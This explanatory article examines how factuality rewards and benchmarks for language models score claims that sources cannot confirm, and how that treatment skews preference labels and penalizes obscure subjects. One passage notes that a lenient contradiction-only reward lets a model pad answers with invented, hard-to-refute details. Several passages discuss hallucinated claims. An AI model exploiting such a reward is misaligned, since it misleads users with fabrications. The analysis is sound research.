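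When the main model later answers the question, part of its reward is the number of checklist items its answer matches, divided by the number it matches or contradicts. This is settled precision with the checklist as the source, and Li and colleagues set it to 0 when both counts are zero. Claims about anything else don't affect this part of the reward. In the standard version, the small model also scores every claim in the answer between 0 and 1, including those that Wikipedia could not settle, so each unconfirmed claim gets its own predicted k. Because the small model was trained only on settled claims, its predictions rely on the assumption that unconfirmed claims resemble settled ones, which is similar to the assumption behind settled precision.

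Li and colleagues search in advance because reinforcement learning needs a score for every new answer the model writes. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes the usual claim-by-claim checkers as too slow for this. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) also saves time, by scoring answers without splitting them into claims. Its method, Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward), has a language model read the whole answer alongside up to eight retrieved passages and look only for contradictions. The reward is 1 if the model finds none and 0 otherwise. Binary RAR is two to four times as fast as VeriScore.

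Binary RAR is an all-or-nothing version of the contradiction-only score. An answer with one contradicted claim gets the same 0 as an answer with ten. An answer made up entirely of unconfirmed claims gets 1, and so does "I don't know". Chen, Asai and colleagues define a correct answer as one in which the evidence supports all the information, but their reward only requires that the evidence contradict none of it. They also trained a comparison model with DPO, choosing its preference pairs by the share of claims that VeriScore rated as supported, so they labeled training data under opposite rules for unconfirmed claims. Binary RAR reduced hallucinations more than the comparison model did, even on a measure that counts unconfirmed claims as false.

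The systems compare as follows:

| System | Treatment of an unconfirmed claim | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FactTune | counts as false | training |
| VeriScore | counts as false | evaluation, and training by others |
| ElementCheck | counts as false in the main tests | evaluation |
| SAFE | no separate label | evaluation |
| Nomad | 0 if the source was readable, 0.25 if not | evaluation |
| *FactBench* | half credit for choosing prompts, none for comparing models | evaluation |
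| FARCA | neutral, if the checker scores it that way | training |
| Li and colleagues' method | dropped from the data, then given a predicted score | training |
| Binary RAR | no penalty | training |

### Dropping whole prompts

Developers also drop entire prompts when they expect the source to have too little information about the subject. Tian and colleagues used only subjects with Wikipedia pages, so answers about anyone else received no label.

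Binary RAR's prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 selected conversations whose answers contained checkable facts. For each prompt, the software then searched Google using the answer from WildChat, saved up to ten pages and discarded the prompt if it had fewer than three documents. Chen, Asai and colleagues explain that sparse evidence often doesn't allow reliable checking.

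Their scoring rule requires such a filter because, without documents, nothing can contradict an answer, and even a complete fabrication earns the full reward. With the supported share, every answer to that prompt would instead score 0. FactTune drops ties, so it would learn nothing from the prompt.

The prompts that remain after filtering may still lack good evidence. The saved pages come from a search based on one earlier answer, so they may not cover different facts that the model being trained brings up. False claims can then pass without a contradiction. Chen, Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the saved pages may not cover everything, but expect them to expose most incorrect answers.

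Benchmarks can have the same gap. *FactBench* began with 294,333 distinct prompts from real users and grouped them by topic. It excluded the 48.5% that fitted no group, to remove "overly-specific prompts referring to niche user requests". A language model then judged whether Google results could verify the answers, and fewer than half of the remaining prompts passed. The benchmark therefore provides little information about the unusual requests for which evidence is hardest to find.

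Dropping a claim at least leaves a count, u, which a developer can publish next to the score, but a discarded prompt doesn't appear in any score. People will still ask the finished model about poorly documented subjects, and its answers will follow habits it learned on better-documented ones.

### Burden of proof and absence of evidence

The usual argument for counting unconfirmed claims as false is that anyone who makes a claim should be able to back it up. Someone reading a model's biography of Yo-Yo Ma can't tell that the concert in Sydney took place but the albums with Lang Lang don't exist. If neither can be confirmed, a cautious writer would leave both out.

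The contradiction-only score also gives models an incentive to add details that nobody has written about, since sources seldom contradict invented details and adding them can improve the score. Dropping unconfirmed claims doesn't directly reward this padding, but it doesn't discourage it either. Of the rules in the first table, only the supported share always falls when an unconfirmed claim is added to an answer with some supported claims.

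The standard reply is that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, especially after a quick search. Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, tested this on claims whose status experts had already recorded in scientific databases. For each of 406 molecular biology claims, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 one abstract that experts had chosen as a reference, and its verdicts matched the databases 60.3% of the time. With five abstracts from an ordinary search instead, its verdicts matched 52.2% of the time. In both cases the model marked too many claims as refuted, which Ai and colleagues attribute to its treating missing support as refutation.

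Half credit, dropping and the contradiction-only score are lenient only toward claims that the checker labels as unconfirmed. If the checker mistakenly labels an unconfirmed claim as contradicted, the claim counts as false under every rule.

Even with a perfect checker, the reply is only partly right. Let t be the share of an answer's claims that are true, c the coverage of the source, and d the probability that the source contradicts a false claim. If the source itself makes no mistakes, the share of unconfirmed claims that are true is

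t(1−c) / [t(1−c) + (1−t)(1−d)]

A developer who wants the score to estimate the share of true claims should set k to this value. Each of the simple rules is then correct under only one condition, unless the claims are all true or all false. Counting unconfirmed claims as false is correct if c = 1, meaning the source supports every true claim. The contradiction-only score is correct if d = 1, meaning the source contradicts every false claim. Dropping unconfirmed claims is correct if c = d, meaning the source contradicts false claims as often as it supports true ones.

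A rough calculation suggests that web search meets none of these conditions. If 57% of the inconclusive claims in Song and colleagues' sample were true, as *FactBench* found for its undecidable statements, then 253 of the 320 claims were true. The search supported 176 of those (70%) and contradicted nine of the 67 false ones (13%). The two studies used different claims and search methods, so these numbers are only illustrative. But c would have to be far lower, or d far higher, for dropping to be a good approximation.

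On these figures, a claim had a 79% chance of being true before the search and a 57% chance after the search failed to settle it. The absence of evidence counted against the claim, but not nearly enough to treat it as false.

The right value of k also changes with coverage. With t and d unchanged, about 18% of unconfirmed claims are true if coverage rises to 95%, as it might for a very well-documented person, and about 75% are true if coverage falls to 30%. Giving unconfirmed claims half credit would then be too generous at 95% coverage and too harsh at 30%.

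## When does the rule change which answer wins?

To build a preference pair, a developer only needs to know which of two answers is better. A poor choice of k is therefore harmless if it lowers both scores but leaves the better answer ahead. It causes harm when the source can confirm or refute more claims in one answer than in the other.

### One pair under each rule

Suppose a model writes two biographies of the same person. Answer A makes 20 claims, of which 8 are supported, 1 is contradicted and 11 are unconfirmed. Answer B makes 10 claims, of which 6 are supported, 2 are contradicted and 2 are unconfirmed.

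| Treatment of unconfirmed claims | Answer A | Answer B | Preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count as false (k = 0) | 0.40 | 0.60 | B |
| Half credit (k = 1/2) | 0.68 | 0.70 | B |
| Drop | 0.89 | 0.75 | A |
| Contradiction-only (k = 1) | 0.95 | 0.80 | A |

If each unconfirmed claim gets the same credit k in both answers, A scores 0.40 + 0.55k and B scores 0.60 + 0.20k. B wins if k is below 4/7 (about 0.57), and A wins if k is above it. Dropping unconfirmed claims gives the same scores as crediting each of A's with 0.89 and each of B's with 0.75, and A has far more of them.

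For any pair of answers, the one with the larger share of supported claims wins at k = 0, and the one with the smaller share of contradicted claims wins at k = 1. Each score changes linearly with k, so the order flips only if one answer has a larger share of both supported and contradicted claims, as B does. An answer with a larger supported share and a smaller contradicted share wins at every k, and it also wins if the developer drops unconfirmed claims.

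The verdicts alone don't determine which answer is more accurate. Depending on how many of the unconfirmed claims are true, anywhere from 40% to 95% of A's claims could be true, and from 60% to 80% of B's. If 57% of the unconfirmed claims were true, the average rate in *FactBench*, A and B would each have about 71% of their claims true. A would be ahead at the higher rate for GPT-4o, and B would be ahead at the lower rates for Llama 3.1. The right label may therefore depend on which model wrote the answers, even when the verdicts are the same.

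Some developers discard pairs like this one. For its DPO experiments, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* took ten answers to each prompt and used the pair with the widest gap in supported share. The gap had to exceed 0.1, and the answers' lengths could differ by only about 10%. Without the length condition, the preferred answers tend to be shorter, and DPO teaches the model to write less. A and B meet the first condition but fail the second if A is about twice as long as B.

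Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) use a different filter in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*. They trained a model to summarize hospital stays and checked its claims against each patient's records. A summary gains 1 point per supported claim, loses 3 per contradicted claim and loses 0.5 per unconfirmed claim. It also gains 0.25 for each claim up to the twelfth, and loses points for repetition and for remarks about the task itself. Ignoring the penalties for repetition and remarks, A would score 2.5 and B 1.5. Liu and colleagues keep a pair only if the scores differ by at least 2 and the numbers of claims differ by at most 6. They would discard A and B because the scores are too close and the numbers of claims too far apart.

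They had good reason to be cautious, because even when their checker flagged a contradiction with a high margin, the flag was right only about 29% of the time on development data. In the 1,513 pairs they kept, the rejected summary had an average of 4.8 apparent contradictions and the preferred one had 0.5. With gaps that large, the treatment of unconfirmed claims should rarely change which summary wins. But the filter also leaves the training data with few direct comparisons between a long answer the source barely covers and a short one it covers well.

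### When both answers have the same coverage

A simple model shows when the order of two answers can be trusted. It is a simplification for illustration and doesn't come from a published paper. As before, t is the share of an answer's claims that are true, c is the coverage of the source, and d is the probability that the source contradicts a false claim. The model assumes that the checker never marks a false claim as supported or a true claim as contradicted. On average, an answer's claims then divide as follows:

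| | Supported | Contradicted | Unconfirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True claims | tc | 0 | t(1−c) |
| False claims | 0 | (1−t)d | (1−t)(1−d) |

The expected supported share is tc, so different values of t and c can give the same share. A share of 0.45 could come from an answer that is 90% true with coverage of 0.5, or from one that is 50% true with coverage of 0.9.

Statisticians know this problem from data in which only some positive cases are labeled and no negative cases are. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give the example of medical records, which list the diseases a doctor has diagnosed but not the ones a patient doesn't have. If every positive case is equally likely to be labeled, the chance of a label is a constant times the chance of being positive. Treating unlabeled cases as negative then makes every estimate of the chance of being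 positive too low but keeps the estimates in the right order.

The same is true of two answers with equal coverage. Their supported shares differ on average by c times the true difference, so the more accurate answer stays ahead by a smaller margin. If d is also equal, any common value of k gives the right order on average, and the true difference shrinks by a factor of

(1−k)·c + k·d

Counting unconfirmed claims as false gives a factor of c, and the contradiction-only score gives a factor of d. If the source supports true claims more often than it contradicts false ones, counting unconfirmed claims as false separates the answers most clearly. This is a better argument for the rule than an appeal to the burden of proof, because it doesn't assume that the unconfirmed claims are false.

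Trials of treatments to stop smoking use the same rule when they count everyone who can't be reached at the end as still smoking. *Interpreting the Outcomes of Automated Internet-Based Randomized Trials* gives the example of a treatment with a true quit rate of 20%. The reported rate is 20% if the trial reaches all its participants, 14% if it reaches 70% of them, and 8% if it reaches 40%. But the rule makes little difference to comparisons between treatments unless dropout rates differ substantially between the groups, according to *Pharmacological and electronic cigarette interventions for smoking cessation in adults*, a review from the medical research network Cochrane.

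Even when coverage is the same for both answers, lower coverage narrows the gap between their supported shares, so the less accurate answer is more likely to come out ahead by chance. Suppose two answers make 20 claims each, 18 of them true in one and 14 in the other, and the search finds support for each true claim independently, with a probability equal to the coverage. With coverage of 0.9, the average supported shares are 0.81 and 0.63, and the less accurate answer comes out ahead in about 1% of cases without a tie. With coverage of 0.4, the averages are 0.36 and 0.28, and it comes out ahead in about a quarter of such cases. Tian and colleagues drop only ties, so they would train on all these wrong labels.

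Requiring a minimum gap removes some of these errors but also removes poorly covered prompts. If the true shares differ by 0.2, the average gap in supported share exceeds 0.1 only when coverage is above 0.5. In its DPO experiments, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* discarded any prompt without a pair that met the conditions. Choosing the pair with the widest gap among ten answers keeps many prompts, but a wide gap is more likely to be due to chance when coverage is low.

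### When coverage differs between the answers

Two answers to the same prompt can also differ in coverage. One biography of a composer might list the prizes and dates that every reference work gives, while another describes the composer's students and early pieces. If the search is limited to the composer's own article, an answer with more claims about other people also has lower coverage.

Suppose the first biography is 70% true with coverage of 0.9, and the second is 90% true with coverage of 0.5. Their expected supported shares are 0.63 and 0.45, so the less accurate biography wins. The second would win only if its coverage were above 0.7, where the two shares are equal (0.9 × 0.7 = 0.7 × 0.9). Longer answers make the wrong order more certain, because their scores tend to be closer to the expected shares.

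Unequal coverage can reverse the order only when the more accurate answer is harder to check. If the more accurate answer has the higher coverage, the gap in supported share can be wider than the true one. Bekker and Davis note that when the chance of a label varies between positive cases, a model can still learn without bias if the developer knows how it varies. For model answers, the developer would need to know the coverage of each answer, which can't be determined from the verdicts.

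The contradiction-only score avoids this particular problem, because its expected value, 1 − (1−t)d, doesn't depend on coverage. With d = 0.1, the two biographies score 0.99 and 0.97, which is the right order. But the gap is only 0.02, or one contradicted claim in 50, and most biographies have fewer than 50 claims.

### When the source rarely contradicts false claims

For a long answer, dropping the unconfirmed claims gives an expected score of about

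tc / [tc + (1−t)d]

This generally equals t only if c = d. *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* (Hughes, Heron and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar condition in medical research. For most regression models, leaving out patients with incomplete records causes no bias if the chance of a complete record doesn't depend on the outcome, once the model accounts for the patients' other recorded characteristics. Here the outcome is whether a claim is true, so a source that confirms true claims much more often than it refutes false ones breaks the condition.

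With c = 0.6 and d = 0.05, an answer that is 50% true has an expected settled precision of about 0.92, and one that is 80% true has 0.98, so a true difference of 30 points shrinks to 6. If each answer makes 20 claims, the first has ten false claims and the second has four. The chance that the source contradicts none of these fourteen is 0.95 to the fourteenth power, or 49%. In nearly half of such pairs, both answers get a perfect score and the developer can't tell from the scores which is more accurate.

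The probability d can also differ between answers. A model that invents vague details about a person's childhood is less likely to be contradicted than one that gets the date of a famous prize wrong. The next table shows the expected scores for three pairs, with the more accurate answer first.

| Pair | Supported share | Settled precision | Contradiction-only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same c and d: t = 0.8 and 0.5, c = 0.6, d = 0.05 | 0.48 and 0.30 | 0.98 and 0.92 | 0.99 and 0.98 |
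| Coverage differs: t = 0.9 and 0.7, c = 0.5 and 0.9, d = 0.1 | 0.45 and 0.63 (wrong order) | 0.98 and 0.95 | 0.99 and 0.97 |
| Contradiction differs: t = 0.8 and 0.5, c = 0.6, d = 0.2 and 0.02 | 0.48 and 0.30 | 0.92 and 0.97 (wrong order) | 0.96 and 0.99 (wrong order) |

Counting unconfirmed claims as false can penalize an answer for true details that are hard to look up, while the two lenient rules can reward an answer for false details that are hard to refute. Which mistake is more common depends on the subject, and the evidence on d varies widely.

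When Song and colleagues had people check claims against search snippets, only 5% of the settled claims were contradicted. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) found that 21% of settled claims were contradicted. They collected answers from eleven language models to 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. Three annotators checked each of 1,913 claims against web pages from a list of vetted domains, mostly those of government bodies, companies, universities and news organizations. They found 929 claims supported, 250 contradicted, 559 unconfirmed and 175 uncheckable.

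Neither study measured how many unconfirmed claims were false, so the true value of d is unknown. The earlier rough calculation, which put d at 0.13 for the first set of claims, gives 0.51 for the second. Part of the difference probably comes from the questions, because officials and newspapers have a reason to correct spreading rumors. The procedure also matters, because Niwa and colleagues gave annotators whole pages instead of snippets, and if one annotator found evidence that settled a claim, that verdict overrode another's "not enough information". A developer can't assume that a value of d measured on rumors also applies to biographies.

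### One cutoff for every prompt

The methods described so far compare answers to the same prompt. Lin and colleagues also did this with one set of 4,950 biographies, ten for each person. If a subject is obscure, all the answers about it tend to lose support, so comparing them with each other cancels much of the loss.

A single cutoff for all prompts doesn't cancel it. Suppose a model writes two answers about a well-documented person and two about an obscure one. For each person, one answer is 80% true and the other is 60% true. Coverage is 0.9 for the well-documented person and 0.4 for the obscure one.

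| | Well documented, 80% true | Well documented, 60% true | Obscure, 80% true | Obscure, 60% true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected supported share | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Cutoff of 0.5 for all prompts | desirable | desirable | undesirable | undesirable |
| Pair within each prompt | preferred | rejected | preferred | rejected |
| Share minus the prompt's average | +0.09 | −0.09 | +0.04 | −0.04 |

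The cutoff accepts the less accurate answer about the well-documented person and rejects the more accurate one about the obscure person. Even an answer with no false claims about the obscure person would have an expected share of only 0.4. Pairs within each prompt give the right order for both people. The last row is closer to the reinforcement learning in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which subtracts the average reward for a prompt from the reward of each answer to that prompt. This also gives the right order, but the answers about the obscure person influence the model less because the gap between them is smaller.

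Huang and Chen (2024) use the cutoff method in *FactAlign*. They train with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each answer, not a pair. They label an answer desirable if its F1@100 is above 0.75. Amatya and colleagues describe this cutoff as the model's own average, but Huang and Chen report it as a fixed number that made about half of the answers desirable.

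For an answer with n claims, of which s are supported (up to 100), F1@100 is 2s/(n+100). An answer with 100 claims needs more than 75 supported ones to be labeled desirable. If all 100 are true but coverage is 0.7, its expected score is 0.70 and it would usually be labeled undesirable. Shorter answers need a higher share of supported claims. Before training, Gemma-2B, the small Google model in the main experiments, averaged 67 claims per answer on test prompts. An answer of that length needs 63 supported claims, or 94%.

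Huang and Chen also label each sentence, and a sentence is desirable only if the source supports every claim in it, so coverage matters even more. If a sentence contains three true claims and the search finds each one independently, the chance of a desirable label is c³, where c is the coverage. That chance is 73% when coverage is 0.9 and 6% when it is 0.4.

The training prompts make low coverage likely. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 30 prompts for each of 38 topics, under instructions to ask about a "very specific and niche" object within the topic. The reference source was a December 2021 copy of Wikipedia, searched with at most two queries per claim, each returning three passages. Coverage can vary widely between subjects. In *LLMPEDIA* (2026), which audits encyclopedia articles written by language models, the share of confirmed claims drops from 94% to 56% as the subjects become more remote.

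Huang and Chen chose Wikipedia to save money and to control the search, and they list its coverage among the method's limitations. To check whether the choice mattered for evaluation, they compared their counts with those from SAFE, which searches Google. Across answers, the correlation was 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims. These results suggest that the two sources rank answers similarly, but the correlation can be high even if one source supports far fewer claims than the other, which matters when a rule uses a fixed cutoff. Longer answers also tend to have more supported claims under either source, which raises the correlation.

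The method worked on average despite the cutoff, since the released model's improvement held up when Amatya and colleagues tested it with web search. Huang and Chen also tried cutoffs of 0.65 and 0.85, and both gave lower scores than the 0.75 cutoff. But those tests average over all subjects, so a gain on well-documented subjects could hide a loss on obscure ones.

### Where the model's assumptions fail

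The assumption that no false claim is supported fits some checkers better than others. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, acceptances based on web search held up much better than those based on Wikipedia passages. Some of the wrongly accepted claims may be true, but others will be false. If the checker marks a false claim as supported with probability f, the expected supported share becomes f + t(c−f). If coverage and f are the same for both answers and f is below c, the order is still right, but the gap shrinks further. An answer that repeats a popular myth could have a much higher f than its rival and win because of it.

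A source can also contradict a true claim, especially if the source is out of date. Niwa and colleagues found that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time, for example when a company changes a policy, so they labeled every claim as of a stated date. Without a stated date, an old copy of Wikipedia may contradict the more up-to-date of two answers, and the outdated answer would then get the better contradiction-only score.

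In practice, missed claims come in groups, because a search that fails to find a film's article leaves every claim about the film unconfirmed. An answer's score then depends on whether a few searches succeed, so labels are less reliable than you would expect from the number of claims. The calculations of chance errors don't account for this grouping, because they assume that the search finds or misses each claim independently.

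The model also assumes a fixed list of claims, but how an answer is split into claims can change the result. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split a single statement about Longwood House, a museum, into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. The first two are easy to support and the last two are opinions, so the same sentence could raise one answer's score and lower another's.

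Scoring an answer by its share of true claims gives every claim the same weight, but only a quarter of the claims that Niwa and colleagues collected directly answered the question. When asked whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan, one model falsely answered that there is normally a fee. An average answer contains about eleven claims, and this error lowers the score no more than a wrong detail about which number to dial.

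## Are obscure people, places and languages marked down?

Answers about obscure subjects usually score lower than answers about famous ones. Models may make more mistakes about obscure subjects, in which case the lower scores are fair. But the reference source may also contain less information about these subjects, leaving more true claims unconfirmed.

The expected share of supported claims is the share of true claims (t) times the coverage (c), so researchers can't tell from a low score alone whether t or c is low. To find out, they have to hold one fixed while the other varies, or ask questions whose answers they already know.

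### Evidence that models know less

Models learn common facts best. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, followed an open model, OLMo-7B, through its training. The more often a fact appeared in the training text, the more likely the model was to recall it, whatever the language.

Questions with known answers show a similar pattern. *Place Matters* (2025) describes a test in which Moayeri and colleagues asked models the same questions about different countries, such as what their populations were. The models were consistently less accurate about countries in sub-Saharan Africa than about those in North America. Reference works give a population for every country, so missing reference data can't explain this gap.

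*FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 2,000 facts from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. The model gave wrong answers to 22% of the questions for English, 36% for languages whose Wikipedia has 10,000 to 100,000 articles, and 44% for languages with smaller Wikipedias. It refused fewer than 3%, so it mostly guessed when it lacked the fact. Newer models may do better, and part of the gap could come from difficulty with the language rather than missing facts.

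Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) found signs of both explanations in *WILDHALLUCINATIONS*. They took 7,917 names of people, places, products and other things from real chatbot conversations, and 52% had no Wikipedia page. Fifteen models wrote a paragraph about each name, and software checked every claim against up to ten web pages from a Google search for that name. The main score was the share of names for which a model answered and the pages supported every claim.

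Models that answered from memory did much worse on rare names than on common ones, while models with web search showed a smaller drop. Both were checked against the same reference pages, so sparse information in those pages can't alone explain the difference. The reference source may still explain part of it, since a model that copies from the web makes claims that a web search can confirm.

All eight models in that comparison also scored lower on names without a Wikipedia page. This included two models that search the web, which suggests that the available pages were part of the problem.

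The strict score magnifies small differences in coverage. GPT-4o made about 27 claims per answer. If all 27 are true and the search finds each one independently, 76% of answers get full support when coverage is 0.99, but only 44% when it is 0.97. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, because the newest models in the test date from the first half of 2024.

### An encyclopedia written from memory

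Saeed and Razniewski, in *LLMPEDIA*, studied obscurity on a much larger scale. They had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, write an encyclopedia article about the American engineer Vannevar Bush without looking anything up. The article contained links to other subjects. Software removed duplicates and generic terms such as "engineer", and the model wrote articles on the subjects that remained. They repeated this process with the links in each new set of articles until the model had written about a million articles.

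The number of links between a subject and Bush is a rough measure of obscurity, because famous subjects tend to appear within fewer links. All ten sampled subjects one link away had a Wikipedia article, but only 102 of 200 did at six links.

A second model, GPT-4.1-nano, audited the articles by taking up to ten claims from each and comparing them with the full text of the Wikipedia article on the same subject. This avoided the risk of a search picking the wrong passage and missing evidence, but the model still had no access to evidence in other articles. It chose from three verdicts and was told never to count a claim as contradicted just because the Wikipedia article didn't mention it.

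| Links from Bush | Articles checked | Supported | Contradicted | Unconfirmed | Possible true share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 94–98% |
| 2 | 184 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% | 85–99% |
| 3 | 168 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% | 80–99% |
| 4 | 134 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% | 73–99% |
| 5 | 111 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% | 69–99% |
| 6 | 102 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% | 56–99% |

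If the verdicts are correct, the last column follows from them. The lower figure assumes that every unconfirmed claim is false, and the higher figure assumes that every one is true. The two figures are only four points apart at one link from Bush, so the rule for unconfirmed claims hardly matters there, but they are 43 points apart at six links.

With a fixed cutoff of 0.75 for the share of claims supported, the average article would pass at a distance of up to three links and fail at four or more, even though Wikipedia contradicts at most 2% of the claims at any distance.

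The table also leaves out subjects without a Wikipedia article. A checker that relied only on the subject's article and counted everything else as unsupported would score those subjects zero. The average at six links would then be about 29% (0.51 × 56%) instead of 56%.

### Wikipedia against selected websites

Saeed and Razniewski also drew 1,000 articles at random from the full million and checked them against two sources, Wikipedia and a collection of other websites. The collection was built around a list of 133 sites, including encyclopedias, government sites, scientific journals and news organizations. The software gave each site a quality score and read up to three pages per subject. It could also use unlisted sites with addresses ending in .edu, .gov or .org, but not Wikipedia or copies of it.

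| Source | Subjects with usable evidence | Supported | Contradicted | Unconfirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 567 of 1,000 | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| Selected websites | 779 of 1,000 | 56.5% | 0.7% | 42.8% |
| Selected websites, subjects not in Wikipedia | 311 of 433 | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

The websites covered more subjects than Wikipedia but confirmed fewer claims about each. Wikipedia therefore supports a larger share of claims if the developer drops subjects without evidence. If the developer keeps those subjects and counts them as zero, the websites support more, about 44% compared with Wikipedia's 39%.

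The extra, more obscure subjects that the websites reached do not explain their lower share of supported claims per subject. Without the 311 subjects that are not in Wikipedia, the websites supported about 56% of the claims about the remaining 468. The gap also appeared for famous subjects. On 1,000 of Wikipedia's most edited topics, Wikipedia supported 86% of GPT-5-mini's claims and the websites supported 76%.

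This is the opposite of what Amatya and colleagues found with biographies, where web search supported more than twice as many claims as Wikipedia did. They ran a Google search for each claim. *LLMPEDIA* searched once for the subject's name, so that an article's wording couldn't influence the choice of evidence, and read at most three pages. A few pages about a subject can easily lack a detail that a search for that detail would find.

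### A coverage problem or hallucination?

As subjects get more remote, the share of unconfirmed claims rises steeply while the share of contradicted claims stays low. Saeed and Razniewski call this "a coverage problem, not a hallucination problem". They conclude that the evidence is missing facts the model states correctly about remote subjects, and that the model isn't stating more falsehoods about them.

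This conclusion depends on how often Wikipedia contradicts false claims, and its articles seldom include information that contradicts a detail a model has made up. A low share of contradicted claims can therefore mean that the model made few errors, or that it made many that Wikipedia doesn't contradict.

The figures at six links fit very different values of d, the probability that the source contradicts a false claim:

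| d | False claims | True claims | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 2% | 98% | 0.57 |
| 0.13 | 8% | 92% | 0.61 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 80% | 0.70 |
| 0.023 | 44% | 56% | 1.00 |

Each row gives 56% supported and 1% contradicted. The first row matches the coverage explanation, the second uses the rough estimate of d for web search from Song and colleagues' sample, and the last represents pure hallucination.

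Saeed and Razniewski also point out that settled precision hardly changes, from 97.9% at one link to 96.5% at six. But settled precision is a fair estimate of accuracy only if c = d. Even on this measure, the model got worse, as the contradicted share of settled claims rose from 1.3% at two and three links to 2.3% at four, 2.4% at five and 3.5% at six. These are small numbers from one or two hundred articles each, but the trend is what you would expect if the model knew less about remote subjects.

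Comparing models gives better evidence because it holds the source fixed. GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B each built an encyclopedia starting from Bush, and Saeed and Razniewski checked 1,000 subjects that all three had covered against the same Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia supported 88.6% of GPT-5-mini's claims, 85.8% of DeepSeek's and 79.1% of Llama's. The published averages imply that about 10% of GPT-5-mini's claims and about 17% of Llama's were unconfirmed.

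Gaps in the source could explain this difference only if Llama's answers included true details that are harder to find. That is possible, but the share of contradicted claims was also about three times as high for Llama, roughly 4% against 1.4%, so invention more likely explains at least some of its extra unconfirmed claims.

Wikipedia had articles on 72% of the subjects that GPT-5-mini and Llama each came up with separately. The share of supported claims was 10 points lower on these subjects than on the shared ones for GPT-5-mini, and almost 15 points lower for Llama. Llama, the weaker model, lost more support on less familiar subjects even though Wikipedia covered the same proportion of them.

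The way a model writes also affects how many of its claims go unconfirmed. In one experiment, GPT-5-mini first listed facts about the subject that it rated with a confidence of at least 0.75, and then wrote the article. On a sample of 500 articles, unconfirmed claims fell from 6.0% to 3.4% and contradicted claims from 4.5% to 3.6%. If the unconfirmed claims were all true facts that Wikipedia happened to omit, we would have less reason to expect them to fall along with the contradicted ones. However, a model may also be most confident about the facts that appear most often in print.

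The coverage explanation still accounts for some cases. A September 2026 paper on *LLMPEDIA* by the same two researchers gives the example of an article about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Wikipedia supported four of the article's ten claims, and the selected websites supported five of the six it left unconfirmed. This success rate is probably unusual, because a large academic conference is better documented online than most subjects four links from Bush.

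In the same paper, Saeed and Razniewski are more cautious about the unconfirmed claims, which they describe as "long-tail knowledge or plausible hallucination, the evidence cannot tell". They also warn that some of the subjects may not exist. If the model invents a person, no source will contradict the biography, and every claim in it will be unconfirmed.

### Checking unconfirmed claims by hand

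The most direct way to settle the question is to have people investigate unconfirmed claims. Saeed and Razniewski had an annotator review 99 of the verdicts based on Wikipedia, and the annotator agreed with 94% of the "unconfirmed" ones. But the annotator saw only the evidence given to the model, so the check shows that this evidence neither confirmed nor contradicted the claims, not whether they were true.

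Zhao, Goyal and colleagues came closer by reviewing every claim that their software had marked as unsupported in three models' answers for 50 randomly chosen names. Between 19% and 27% of these claims, depending on the model, had been marked wrongly, because the search had missed the evidence or the checking model had misread it. The rest were errors by the models that wrote the answers.

That supports the hallucination explanation, but only for subjects with some presence on the web. Zhao, Goyal and colleagues removed names that had no usable pages left, and those would have been the hardest to check. They didn't report the hand-check results separately for names with and without Wikipedia pages, so we can't tell from them whether the checker made more mistakes on obscure names.

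Other hand checks gave different rates, from 10% for the unsupported claims in Min and colleagues' study to 57% for the undecidable statements in *FactBench*. The three studies used different models and sources, and two of them mixed contradicted claims with unconfirmed ones, so they don't establish a single rate.

They do suggest what is plausible for GPT-5-mini's most remote articles. If 10% of the unconfirmed claims at six links were true, about 60% of all claims would be true. If 25% were true, the total would be about 67%, and if 57% were true, about 81%. At any of these rates, coverage and hallucination both contribute. Nobody has investigated whether a sample of claims from six links away is true, and a few hundred would narrow the range considerably.

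### Wikipedia in other languages

Many local politicians and other regional figures have no article in English but may have one in their own language. *Multi-FAct* (Shafayat, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such articles can serve as the reference source in place of an English one.

They used biographies of 157 people, which Min and colleagues' annotators had already checked by hand. They took these people's Wikipedia articles in eight other languages, translated them into English with GPT-3.5 and scored the biographies against the translations. The error is the difference between this automatic score and the score from the human labels.

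The error was close to zero with the English article, larger with French, Spanish and German articles, and larger still with Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic ones. It fell steadily as article length increased, as you would expect if short articles leave true claims unconfirmed.

Combining articles from several languages reduced the error. With the articles from all the Asian languages together, the error in the supported share was 0.2, or 20 percentage points, which was smaller than with any one of those languages and close to the error with a single European language. Combining the European languages, or all eight languages, brought the error close to zero. Combining languages doesn't help when a person's only article is short and in one language, as Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge.

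The human labels were based on English Wikipedia, so accepting a claim that only the Korean article supported would count as an error. The test therefore measures how well other editions reproduce the verdicts based on English Wikipedia, and it can't reveal true claims that English Wikipedia omits.

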